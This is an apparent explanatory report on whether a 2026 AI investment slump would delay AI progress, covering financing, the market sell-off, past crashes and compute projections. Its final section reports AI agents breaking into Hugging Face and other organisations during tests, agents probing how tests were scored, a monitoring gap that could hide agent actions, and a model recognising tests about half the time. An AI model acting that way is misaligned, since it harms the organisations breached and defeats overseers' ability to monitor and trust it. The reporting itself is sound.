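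That argument works better for buildings than for chips. According to Realtid, the ECB finds that the debts run longer than the useful life of many of the assets they pay for, especially advanced chips. A company might still be paying for old chips when it needs to buy new ones. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* also reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029.

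### Suppliers that fund their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a new AI company. A private fund lends the AI company another $20 billion, with the chips as collateral. The AI company spends all $30 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $9 billion to make.

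The chipmaker reports $30 billion in sales, although a third of that was its own money. After paying for the shares and for making the chips, it has $11 billion more cash than before. The AI company has its chips, and at 10% interest over five years it must pay the lender about $5.3 billion a year. What happens next depends on its customers:

- **If they pay $10 billion a year,** the company can repay the loan and probably cover its electricity and staff. The chipmaker's shares may gain value, and the early funding will have helped a sound business start sooner.
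- **If they pay only $3 billion a year,** the company defaults. The chipmaker's $10 billion stake becomes worthless, and the company orders no more chips. If the chipmaker guaranteed that the used chips would sell for $12 billion and they fetch only $8 billion, it also owes the lender $4 billion.

The chipmaker reports the same sales whether or not the AI company has enough customers, so investors can't use those sales to tell which is true. The chipmaker also takes its losses all at once, at the same time as it loses future sales.

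Real deals can combine all of these parts. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centres. Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr counted more than $100 billion of stakes that hyperscalers and chipmakers hold in AI developers and cloud start-ups.

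Lichtenberg notes that Alphabet and Amazon record income when their Anthropic shares rise in value, even if they have sold none. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in his foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

### How much money AI brings in

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, more than double that of a year earlier. Like other American companies' quarterly results, this figure has not had a full audit. It measures what companies spend on building AI, rather than what anyone earns from using it.

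Revenue at the AI developers is a better measure of demand, but the latest news about it comes from unnamed sources. On 4 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026). Even if the report is right, OpenAI's revenue may still be growing quickly, because the targets may have been ambitious.

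If everything in the $828 billion plan lasted six years, AI would have to earn the five companies about $138 billion a year to cover the cost of what they bought in 2026. That excludes electricity, staff, interest and purchases made in other years.

PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. In its benchmark, 73% of large companies expected to increase theirs over the next year. These plans predate the sell-off, and many of the buyers expect to wait years for a payoff. Croucher reports that the ECB found hyperscalers' earnings had so far been broadly in line with expectations.

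### Three events that people call a burst bubble

A "burst bubble" can mean falling share prices, a credit squeeze or a cut in capital spending. They often happen together, but only a cut in capital spending directly reduces compute.

When share prices fall, data centres keep running and companies still have the same cash. The fall mainly affects companies that need to sell new shares, because they must give up more of the business to raise the same amount. This is a bigger problem for an unprofitable AI developer than for Microsoft.

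In a credit squeeze, lenders charge more or refuse to lend at all. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years. At 7% interest it pays about $244 million a year, and at 18% about $320 million. It would need to earn nearly a third more from the same chips to cover the payments, so it might decide not to buy them. Hyperscalers could still buy chips with their own cash.

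A cut in capital spending would reduce only the compute that companies add, because the chips they already own keep working. The effect also depends on whether companies cut current spending or planned increases. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites April forecasts from several banks that AI capital spending will reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it stayed at the 2026 level of $828 billion, companies would still add at least as much compute as in 2026, provided the price of chips per unit of computation didn't rise.

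### The sell-off from October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, lost more than 5% in October, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. On 30 October it fell 2.9%, its worst day since June, after the large technology companies reported their latest spending. The companies in the Nasdaq 100, the exchange's largest non-financial companies, lost more than $1 trillion in value that day. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worries about spending and free cash flow, and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that chip shares fell 27% between early October and mid-November.

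The worst week followed, from 16 to 20 November. The Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Nvidia's shares fell 23%, even though the company reported that its revenue had doubled.

Investors had several reasons to sell that had little to do with how well AI works, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of whether they had lost confidence in the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and ten-year government bonds paid nearly 5%, which made shares less attractive. Anthropic's listing, the largest ever, tested how much investors would pay for an AI developer. Some investors also expected tighter limits on data centres after the midterm elections.

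Lenders became more cautious too. On 25 November the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price, so it roughly indicates what new borrowing would cost. The price of insurance against default reached records for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and Alphabet, though this does not mean that default is likely, especially for a company as profitable as Alphabet. iAfrica reports that some companies shelved plans to sell bonds after a recent sell-off.

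The weakest borrowers already faced a credit squeeze. The squeeze was milder for hyperscalers, which could still borrow, but Realtid reports that they were paying more than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds.

Shares then partly recovered. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 closed 0.9% higher at 27,611 on 3 December, after coming close to its mid-November level during the day. Many chip shares continued to rise. Anthropic, which had traded well below its $83 offer price the week before, gained 8% to a record high. A warning about AI security risks contributed much to the day's gains by leading investors to buy shares in security companies.

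AI shares fell again the next day. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) gives these figures for 4 December, with an hour of trading left:

| Index or company | Change on the day |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.4% |
| AMD (chipmaker) | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | −8.1% |
| Broadcom (chipmaker) | −8.1% |
| CoreWeave | −12% |

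More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so the sell-off was mainly in AI and other technology shares. The report about OpenAI's revenue targets increased worries about whether AI will earn enough to justify the investment. That report is more directly relevant to demand for AI than interest rates or Huang's resignation are. Inquisitr also cites a report by the news site Semafor that Nvidia might delay a quarterly regulatory filing.

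Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between 6 and 12 November, before the worst week of the sell-off. CNA reports that 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Mint reports that those who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Respondents considered hyperscalers' bonds the most likely source of a credit crisis, ahead of private credit, but only 3% expected a recession.

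Fund managers do not set these budgets, but they can make it harder for companies to ignore them. It is unclear whether any large company has cut its plans for 2027. Croucher reports that Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers. If Nvidia invests less and guarantees fewer loans, neoclouds may have to buy fewer chips even if the hyperscalers keep to their plans.

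### How often booming industries crash

Economists disagree about whether anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, argued that a steep rise in prices does not reliably predict poor returns. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this claim using data on American industries from 1926 to 2014.

They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from an earlier slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

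They found 40 such booms, and 21 ended in a crash. The chance of a crash increased with the size of the boom:

| Gain over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 20% |
| 100% | about 50% |
| 150% | about 80% |

Fama was right that returns after a boom were not unusually low on average, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. But a steep rise did make a crash much more likely. Volatile prices and many sales of new shares, among other features of a boom, helped predict which industries would crash. This year's surge in companies going public would count as a warning sign.

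These rates are difficult to apply to AI because AI companies belong to several industries, including chips, software and cloud computing, and the size of the boom depends on which ones an investor counts and when the two years begin. The sample is also small, at forty cases, and the cases are not independent, since several come from the technology boom of the late 1990s.

The test covers only share prices, not whether lenders stopped lending or companies stopped building, or for how long. A 40% fall in chip shares would count as a crash even if chipmakers sold more chips the following year.

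## Would an investment correction delay AI for decades?

An investment correction would probably delay AI by years. For it to cause a delay of decades, five things would all have to be true:

1. AI shares and funding fall severely.
2. Companies cut their capital spending for years as a result.
3. Nobody else, such as a government or a richer company, makes up the difference.
4. AI progress depends on compute that keeps growing.
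5. The slump continues even after customers want enough AI to justify new investment.

*How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* (Pretentious Penguin, 2026), written after the worst week of the sell-off, asks whether investors might refuse to pay for the compute needed to reach superintelligence, even if continued investment would produce it in one to five years. This could happen if AI is very useful but hard to profit from. The blog post *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that free models are only a few months to a year behind the best paid ones, which limits what the leading companies can charge.

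### Would spending fall and stay down?

A severe fall in AI shares is plausible. In the study by Greenwood, Shleifer and You, about half of the steep industry booms ended in a crash within two years. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives at least an 80% chance of a large fall in both AI investment and AI share prices within five years. Its author later raised the figure to 90%. But the forecast only requires the fall to last three months, which is short compared with the years it takes to build a large data centre.

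Share prices can also fall a long way without slowing research. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, as Benjamin Todd notes in *AI stocks could crash* (2024), but OpenAI still pretrained GPT-4 that year.

Todd originally thought the hyperscalers could keep investing through a crash because their revenue doesn't depend much on the economy. He later told a reader that this had become less plausible, since borrowing now pays for more of the investment and capital spending has grown relative to revenue. He agreed that AI progress would slow a lot if investment fell significantly and stayed down.

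Compute would keep growing for a while even after a large cut in investment. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year.

Suppose this year's chips supply 100 units of compute. At 2.5-fold growth, the chips from all earlier years supply about 67 more, for a total of 167. What happens next year depends on spending:

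- **If spending stays flat,** the new chips add about 150 units, and total compute grows by 90%.
- **If spending halves,** they add about 75 units, and the total still grows by 45%.

This leaves out chips that wear out, but few chips are old enough for that to matter yet. Total compute would shrink only if companies retired more computing power than they bought.

Construction and contracts add a further lag. Todd thinks a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to have any effect, and by then new advances might have attracted more investment.

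### Who else would pay?

Profitable technology companies are the most likely replacement for outside investors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in April 2026 five hyperscalers owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The largest builders' operating earnings no longer cover all of their spending, but they still cover most of it. Some can also ignore unhappy shareholders for longer than others. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* notes that Mark Zuckerberg has the formal power to decide what Meta does, though even he must give some weight to the share price.

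OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors than Google does. A commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines*, a post about how investors affect AI forecasts, suggests that in a long slump advanced AI research might survive only inside profitable technology companies or with state support. Google could fund its own work, and Microsoft and Amazon could support OpenAI and Anthropic.

A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects models in 2031 to use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as the models in use when the comment was written, and thinks a burst bubble could reduce that by up to a factor of three. When compute triples or quadruples every year, a threefold shortfall is about one year of growth. Surviving companies such as Google could hire researchers from failed companies and buy their nearly finished data centres. The commenter thinks revenue of $40–80 billion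 at one company would pay for enough compute by 2030. Anthropic is already spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, although some of that money comes from investors.

Governments might also pay. The commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that the United States and China would each spend state money rather than risk losing to the other. That is possible, but it is a guess and isn't based on any commitment by either government.

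China is less exposed to an American crash and could keep spending on AI, but it might not continue the research that American companies had stopped. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that China's policy and investment focus on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services rather than on building frontier models for their own sake.

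Investment from the Gulf states is uncertain too. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt it, though probably without derailing the build-out as a whole.

Companies could also keep their chips but do less research with them. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that investors who want profits will push companies towards products such as customer-service agents, which require different skills from AI research. An automated AI researcher earns little until it leads to something much more capable, so it would be an obvious project to cut.

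This argument was stronger before coding assistants became a major source of revenue. A company that improves its coding assistant to win customers also gets a better tool for its own researchers. Pressure for profits would therefore hurt some research much more than the rest, with projects that might take ten years to pay off in the most danger.

### What happened after earlier crashes

None of the best-known precedents stopped funding for twenty years. The figures in this table are approximate.

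| Crash | Funding | Use | Technical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railway mania, 1840s | Shares fell by two-thirds in five years, and construction spending fell from 1847 into the early 1850s | Kept growing | Continued |
| Telecom bust, from 2000 | US telecom companies' capital spending halved in three years | Kept growing | Continued |
| First AI winter, from 1973 | Public money was scarce for six to ten years | Very little to begin with | Slowed |
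| Second AI winter, from 1987 | Money was scarce until the mid-1990s | Fell in the main commercial market | Continued, mostly with other methods |

Transformer quotes Andrew Odlyzko, a University of Minnesota mathematician who studies financial bubbles and who calls the railway mania the largest technology bubble in history, measured by real investment relative to the size of the economy. At its peak in 1847, railway construction took about 7% of Britain's national income. The ECB estimates that AI investment is more than 3% of US GDP a year.

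Investors lost heavily because the companies had underestimated their costs and expected revenue to arrive much sooner than it did. But trains kept running on nearly all the completed lines, because fares and freight covered the operating costs. Britain had more than 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, roughly three times as much as before the mania.

A finished railway stays useful without further expansion, but AI progress currently seems to depend on using more compute each year. A pause in investment could therefore slow research even if everyone kept using the existing models. So the railways are better evidence that people would keep using AI after a crash than that AI would keep improving.

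Railway crashes could also damage the wider economy. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, tells Transformer that today's interlocking investments remind her of the American railway boom that preceded the panic of 1873 and a global depression. A depression would set AI back more than a crash confined to technology shares, because it would also reduce the profits and taxes that might replace the lost investment.

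During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Odlyzko found at the time that it was only doubling each year. In the bust that followed, several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their value.

The Nasdaq took 15 years to return to its March 2000 peak, but people kept using the internet. Companies had built so much capacity that they needed little new cable for years. AI companies could overbuild in the same way. A glut of data centres would discourage them from building more, but it would also make compute cheap for researchers.

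There was no sign of a glut in May, when Epoch found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But more use does not guarantee more revenue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. At that rate, a company that kept selling the same ability would have to sell five to ten times as much each year to maintain its revenue. Falling prices could therefore attract many new customers without producing the revenue investors expect.

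**The AI winters** are the most worrying precedents, because funders lost interest in AI itself. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science research council that AI had failed to deliver what researchers had promised. The council stopped funding most university AI research, and large-scale public funding did not return until 1983. The American military's research agency also cut its support in the mid-1970s. Investment recovered in the early 1980s, when companies began buying expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists.

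The second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. Funding became scarce again, but researchers in less fashionable areas continued to publish, including influential work on neural networks in 1989 and 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

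The breakthrough that started the present boom came in 2012, 25 years after the second winter began. Not all of that time should be counted as a delay, because the 2012 system learned from more than a million labelled images on graphics chips, and in 1987 researchers had neither the images nor chips that were nearly powerful enough. More funding would probably have produced some ideas sooner, but it could not have made the hardware arrive decades earlier.

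AI also has many more paying customers now than it did before either winter. Another commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* notes that revenue grew about 3.5-fold at OpenAI and 9-fold at Anthropic in one year, with much of it from coding. When the military cut its AI grants in the 1970s, researchers had no comparable business to replace them.

### What would be left after a crash

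Railway track lasts for decades. Optical fibre wears out sooner, but Transformer notes that much of its cost is in the trenches and ducts, which also last for decades. AI chips lose their value much faster.

At Epoch's rate of improvement, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much performance after three years. A three-year-old chip would therefore be worth at most 30% of its original price, and a five-year-old chip about 14%, even without wear. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin, says that running AI makes chips deteriorate quickly.

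Whether the investment pays off depends heavily on depreciation. According to Transformer, the investor Harris Kupperman first estimated that the industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on its 2025 capital spending. He raised the estimate to at least $320 billion after accounting for how quickly AI data centres become obsolete.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, expects some AI data centres to be useful for only three to five years. They are also hard to repurpose. Their chips are good at mathematics but inefficient at general computing, and companies often build the centres far from cities, where land and power are cheap. Carlotta Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, says data centres resemble expensive steel plants more than railways, because they make a product instead of connecting people to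 a market.

These objections matter less for AI research than for the wider economy. A researcher training a model doesn't need a data centre that can also store backups, or one close to customers. Transformer suggests that a company with enough money could buy compute very cheaply after a crash and might even speed up its research. Kshirsagar doubts that cheap old chips would help newcomers challenge the largest companies, which can afford the latest hardware. But it makes little difference to the delay whether a newcomer or Google makes the progress.

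AI developers could also use a larger share of the chips that already exist. Epoch found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Buying capacity from struggling cloud companies would let them keep growing for a while without new data centres.

Cheap chips would help for a few years at most, but power plants and transmission lines would last much longer. The Bulletin reports that utilities expect to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030. Other customers would use some of this infrastructure, but developers could use whatever remained available to rebuild faster once investors returned.

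### The case for decades without a crash

Spending might level off simply because it cannot keep growing at the present rate. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov sets out how this could slow AI for decades:

1. The compute in a leading training system was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounted for about 1.4-fold growth, and larger budgets for most of the rest.
2. At that pace, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nobody would pay the second price unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success.
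3. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year.
4. Between 2022 and 2028, training compute would grow about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

The same increase would have taken about six years at the old pace, so taking 22 years would make it 16 years late. With Epoch's newer estimate of 49% a year, it would take 19 years and arrive 13 years late. Either delay would be serious but shorter than two decades.

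Nesov's forecast applies only if AI fails to reach crucial levels of capability by about 2030. In the comments, readers questioned several of his assumptions. Chip designers make large profits on each chip and would probably have to lower their prices in a slump. Fortune (2026) reports a market analyst's prediction that these profit margins will collapse. Nesov estimates that removing them could cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would save 2.8 of the 22 years. He also noted that today's largest technology companies can spend three to four times as much a year, after inflation, as the biggest projects of the dot-com boom cost. Assuming a similar threefold rise in what companies can spend between the late 2020s and 2050, he moved the date from 2050 to about 2045. He expected spending to slump painfully in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower level, rather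 than rise gradually.

One reader objected that if spending on chips stops growing, chipmakers may spend less on research, and chips may improve more slowly. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's recent GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. That is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year over roughly nine years, and for most of that time companies spent far less on AI chips than they do now. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show what would happen if spending fell sharply.

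### How many years a slump would add

The link between compute growth and time-horizon growth lets us estimate the delay. The figures below are arithmetic, not a forecast. A 16-hour horizon must double seven times to reach a working year, which would take 2.3 years at the present rate of one doubling every four months.

Suppose that compute is growing fivefold a year. Epoch finds that spending on compute is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the compute they rent gets cheaper as fast as chips do, their compute is growing between 4.5- and 6-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, which is 1.4-fold a year on the older estimate and about 1.5-fold on Epoch's current one.

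| Change in yearly compute growth | Time per doubling | Seven doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5× to 1.4× | 19 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| From 5× to 1.5× | 16 months | 9.4 years | 7 years |
| From 2.5× to 1.5× | 9 months | 5.4 years | 3 years |
| From 5× to 1.5×, but algorithms still improve 3× a year | 7 months | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| From 5× to 1.2×, because spending falls by a fifth every year | 37 months | 21 years | 19 years |

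The row that starts at 2.5-fold uses the worldwide growth in new computing capacity instead of the growth at the leading companies. A spending freeze reduces this growth less, because more than two-fifths of it comes from cheaper chips.

A delay of about two decades would require spending to fall by a fifth every year for over 20 years, which would leave it below 1% of its starting level. None of the earlier crashes came close to that. The railway and telecom busts ended within a few years, and the AI winters lasted about a decade at most.

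A freeze could also delay transformative AI by decades if it requires a much longer horizon. In the 1.5-fold case, each doubling takes about a year longer than it does now, so a 20-year delay would require about 20 doublings. By then, the horizon would be more than 8,000 working years. A freeze is therefore a greater concern if AI must complete projects of that size before it can transform the economy than if a one-year horizon is enough.

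Several other things would stretch the delay:

- **A slower starting pace.** At the older rate of seven months per doubling, a fall from 5-fold to 1.5-fold growth causes a delay of about 12 years instead of 7.
- **Slower improvement in chips.** If chips improved by only 20% a year, flat spending would have the same effect as the falling spending in the table.
- **A loss of people.** Research teams might scatter, and talented students might choose other fields.

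Other factors would shorten the delay. If spending stayed flat for five years and compute then returned to growing fivefold a year, the delay would be a little under four years. Developers that doubled their share of the world's existing compute would gain the equivalent of 1.7 years of growth at 1.5-fold a year. A freeze would also take time to affect research. A commenter on Nesov's post guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Meanwhile, companies would learn to use their existing compute and staff more efficiently.

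Some slowdown may happen even without a crash. For instance, companies have increased training compute partly by running each training job for longer. Epoch AI estimates that this has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027. They might compensate by using more chips, but the money to buy them would be scarce in a slump.

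### Would algorithms keep improving?

The largest disagreement is about algorithms. The Whitfill model assumes that they improve more slowly when the compute for experiments grows more slowly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues instead that even if investment levels off as a share of GDP, algorithms will keep improving about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. Together, these improvements would multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years.

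In the table, this difference changes the delay from seven years to two. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. Researchers have untested ideas and can learn more from the experiments they already run, so progress would not slow immediately. But they can confirm many improvements only in large experiments. If compute stayed nearly flat for ten years, threefold improvement every year would be hard to sustain, especially since researchers would have used up many of the easier ideas.

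AI assistance makes the optimistic assumption more plausible than it was a few years ago. Coding agents let a small team run and analyse more experiments, and they would still work after an investment crash. Each agent also needs less compute than before. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew only 2.6-fold. A company with a fixed number of chips might therefore be able to run more agents each year. It is much less clear whether those agents could replace large training experiments.

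### What forecasters expect

The few people who have given an estimate mostly expect a small delay. In 2024 Todd wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his timeline by "a couple of years". That is close to the table's estimate for the case where algorithms keep improving. But he was writing about share prices, before AI companies relied so heavily on debt, and a cut in capital spending would cause a longer delay.

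Zvi Mowshowitz expects a financial crisis in AI to have at most a modest effect on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. A reader objected that short timelines depend on companies raising huge sums for data centres, staff and data, which a crisis would make much harder. That objection is right about OpenAI and Anthropic, but weaker for Google, which has a large, profitable business. It is also stronger against forecasts for the 2030s than against those for 2027 or 2028, because companies have already bought or ordered much of the compute they will use by 2027 or 2028.

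Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects progress to slow for a different reason. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because each increase in compute will bring smaller gains. He suggests that scaling might become about half as important as it has been, though he allows for new methods that would restore its importance. He expects this slowdown even without a crash, but it could help cause one, since investors are paying for ever larger data centres because they expect much better models.

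If investors sold because more compute had stopped improving AI, the crash would be partly the result of a technical problem, and restoring the funding would not restore the old pace of progress. Todd's estimate of a couple of years and most of the delays in the table would be too short, because they depend on more compute still making AI more capable.

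## What the AI incidents of 2026 led to

A government could stop AI development even while investors were willing to fund it, most likely after an AI system had caused obvious harm. In 2026 AI agents broke into the computer systems of several organisations, and AI companies, the White House and Congress responded. So far these responses have delayed AI by weeks.

### How a harm becomes a rule

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), he calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden, rare and harmful, or if it suggests that worse harm is possible. The public and officials learn about it at almost the same time, so officials can't keep it quiet, and people start listening to groups that already wanted a new rule.

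Passing a law takes more than attention to a problem. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes how the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood mostly develop separately. Occasionally all three line up for a short time, which Kingdon calls a policy window. Someone who has promoted a proposal for years can then present it as the answer to a new problem.

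Together, these ideas suggest four conditions for turning a harm into a rule:

- The harm is visible to people outside the industry.
- Politicians agree on the cause, and therefore roughly on what to fix.
- Somebody has already written a workable proposal.
- A coalition has enough votes to pass it.

The process most often stops between the hearings and the vote, because attention fades, officials feel they have already done something, or supporters of action can't agree on a bill. When the conditions are met, a law can follow quickly. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

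### The break-ins and their causes

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

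Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. Google also disclosed a breach, and another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

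By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The main reported harm was unauthorised access, which is much less visible to the public than deaths or a long power cut. The incidents count as focusing events mainly because they suggest that worse could happen. Still, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills.

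The agents' developer was fairly easy to identify. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A developer that runs agents on its own computers can check what they did, but outsiders depend on its records and its willingness to share them. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this.

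Politicians disagree much more about the underlying cause. Senator Bernie Sanders says companies are losing control of their technology and wants to ban superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley treats the break-ins as a product-liability problem. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he takes no position on whether AI threatens humanity, but wants companies to pay for the damage if they design agents recklessly. Senator Rand Paul thinks Congress doesn't yet understand the technology well enough to impose broad rules.

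METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. A politician could take this narrower explanation as a reason to require safer testing without limiting how capable models become. Some sceptics also argue that talk of an AI catastrophe could lead to regulation that favours the largest companies over smaller competitors, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state.

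### Company pauses lasted weeks

OpenAI responded fastest. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring.

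OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller training runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the hold to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

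Later that month, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

If OpenAI put its largest run on hold no earlier than 20 July, when it discovered the compromise, the hold lasted at most 39 days. Adding the September pause gives a rough upper limit of 50 days on the delay. The actual delay to OpenAI's research was probably shorter, because some work continued throughout the summer.

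The new safeguards also add lasting overhead. Help Net Security reports that monitoring takes extra compute, estimated at 20% of the inference compute (used to run trained models) that OpenAI monitors. If all of the company's compute carried this overhead and its compute grew fivefold a year, growth would make up the loss in about six weeks. Moving research to more secure systems has also caused delays that OpenAI calls significant.

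Other companies slowed some of their work. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a model costs the company revenue, but it need not stop researchers from working on the next one.

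In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez (2026) argues that competition keeps companies from pausing for longer. A company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to be the first to slow down. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Rodriguez expects this pressure to increase as AI does more of the research. A one-month pause today puts a company about a month behind. A rival with fully automated research might make several months' worth of progress during the same pause.

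A company also needs a way to decide when a pause can end. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often models went beyond their authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0% for Astra. But Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it.

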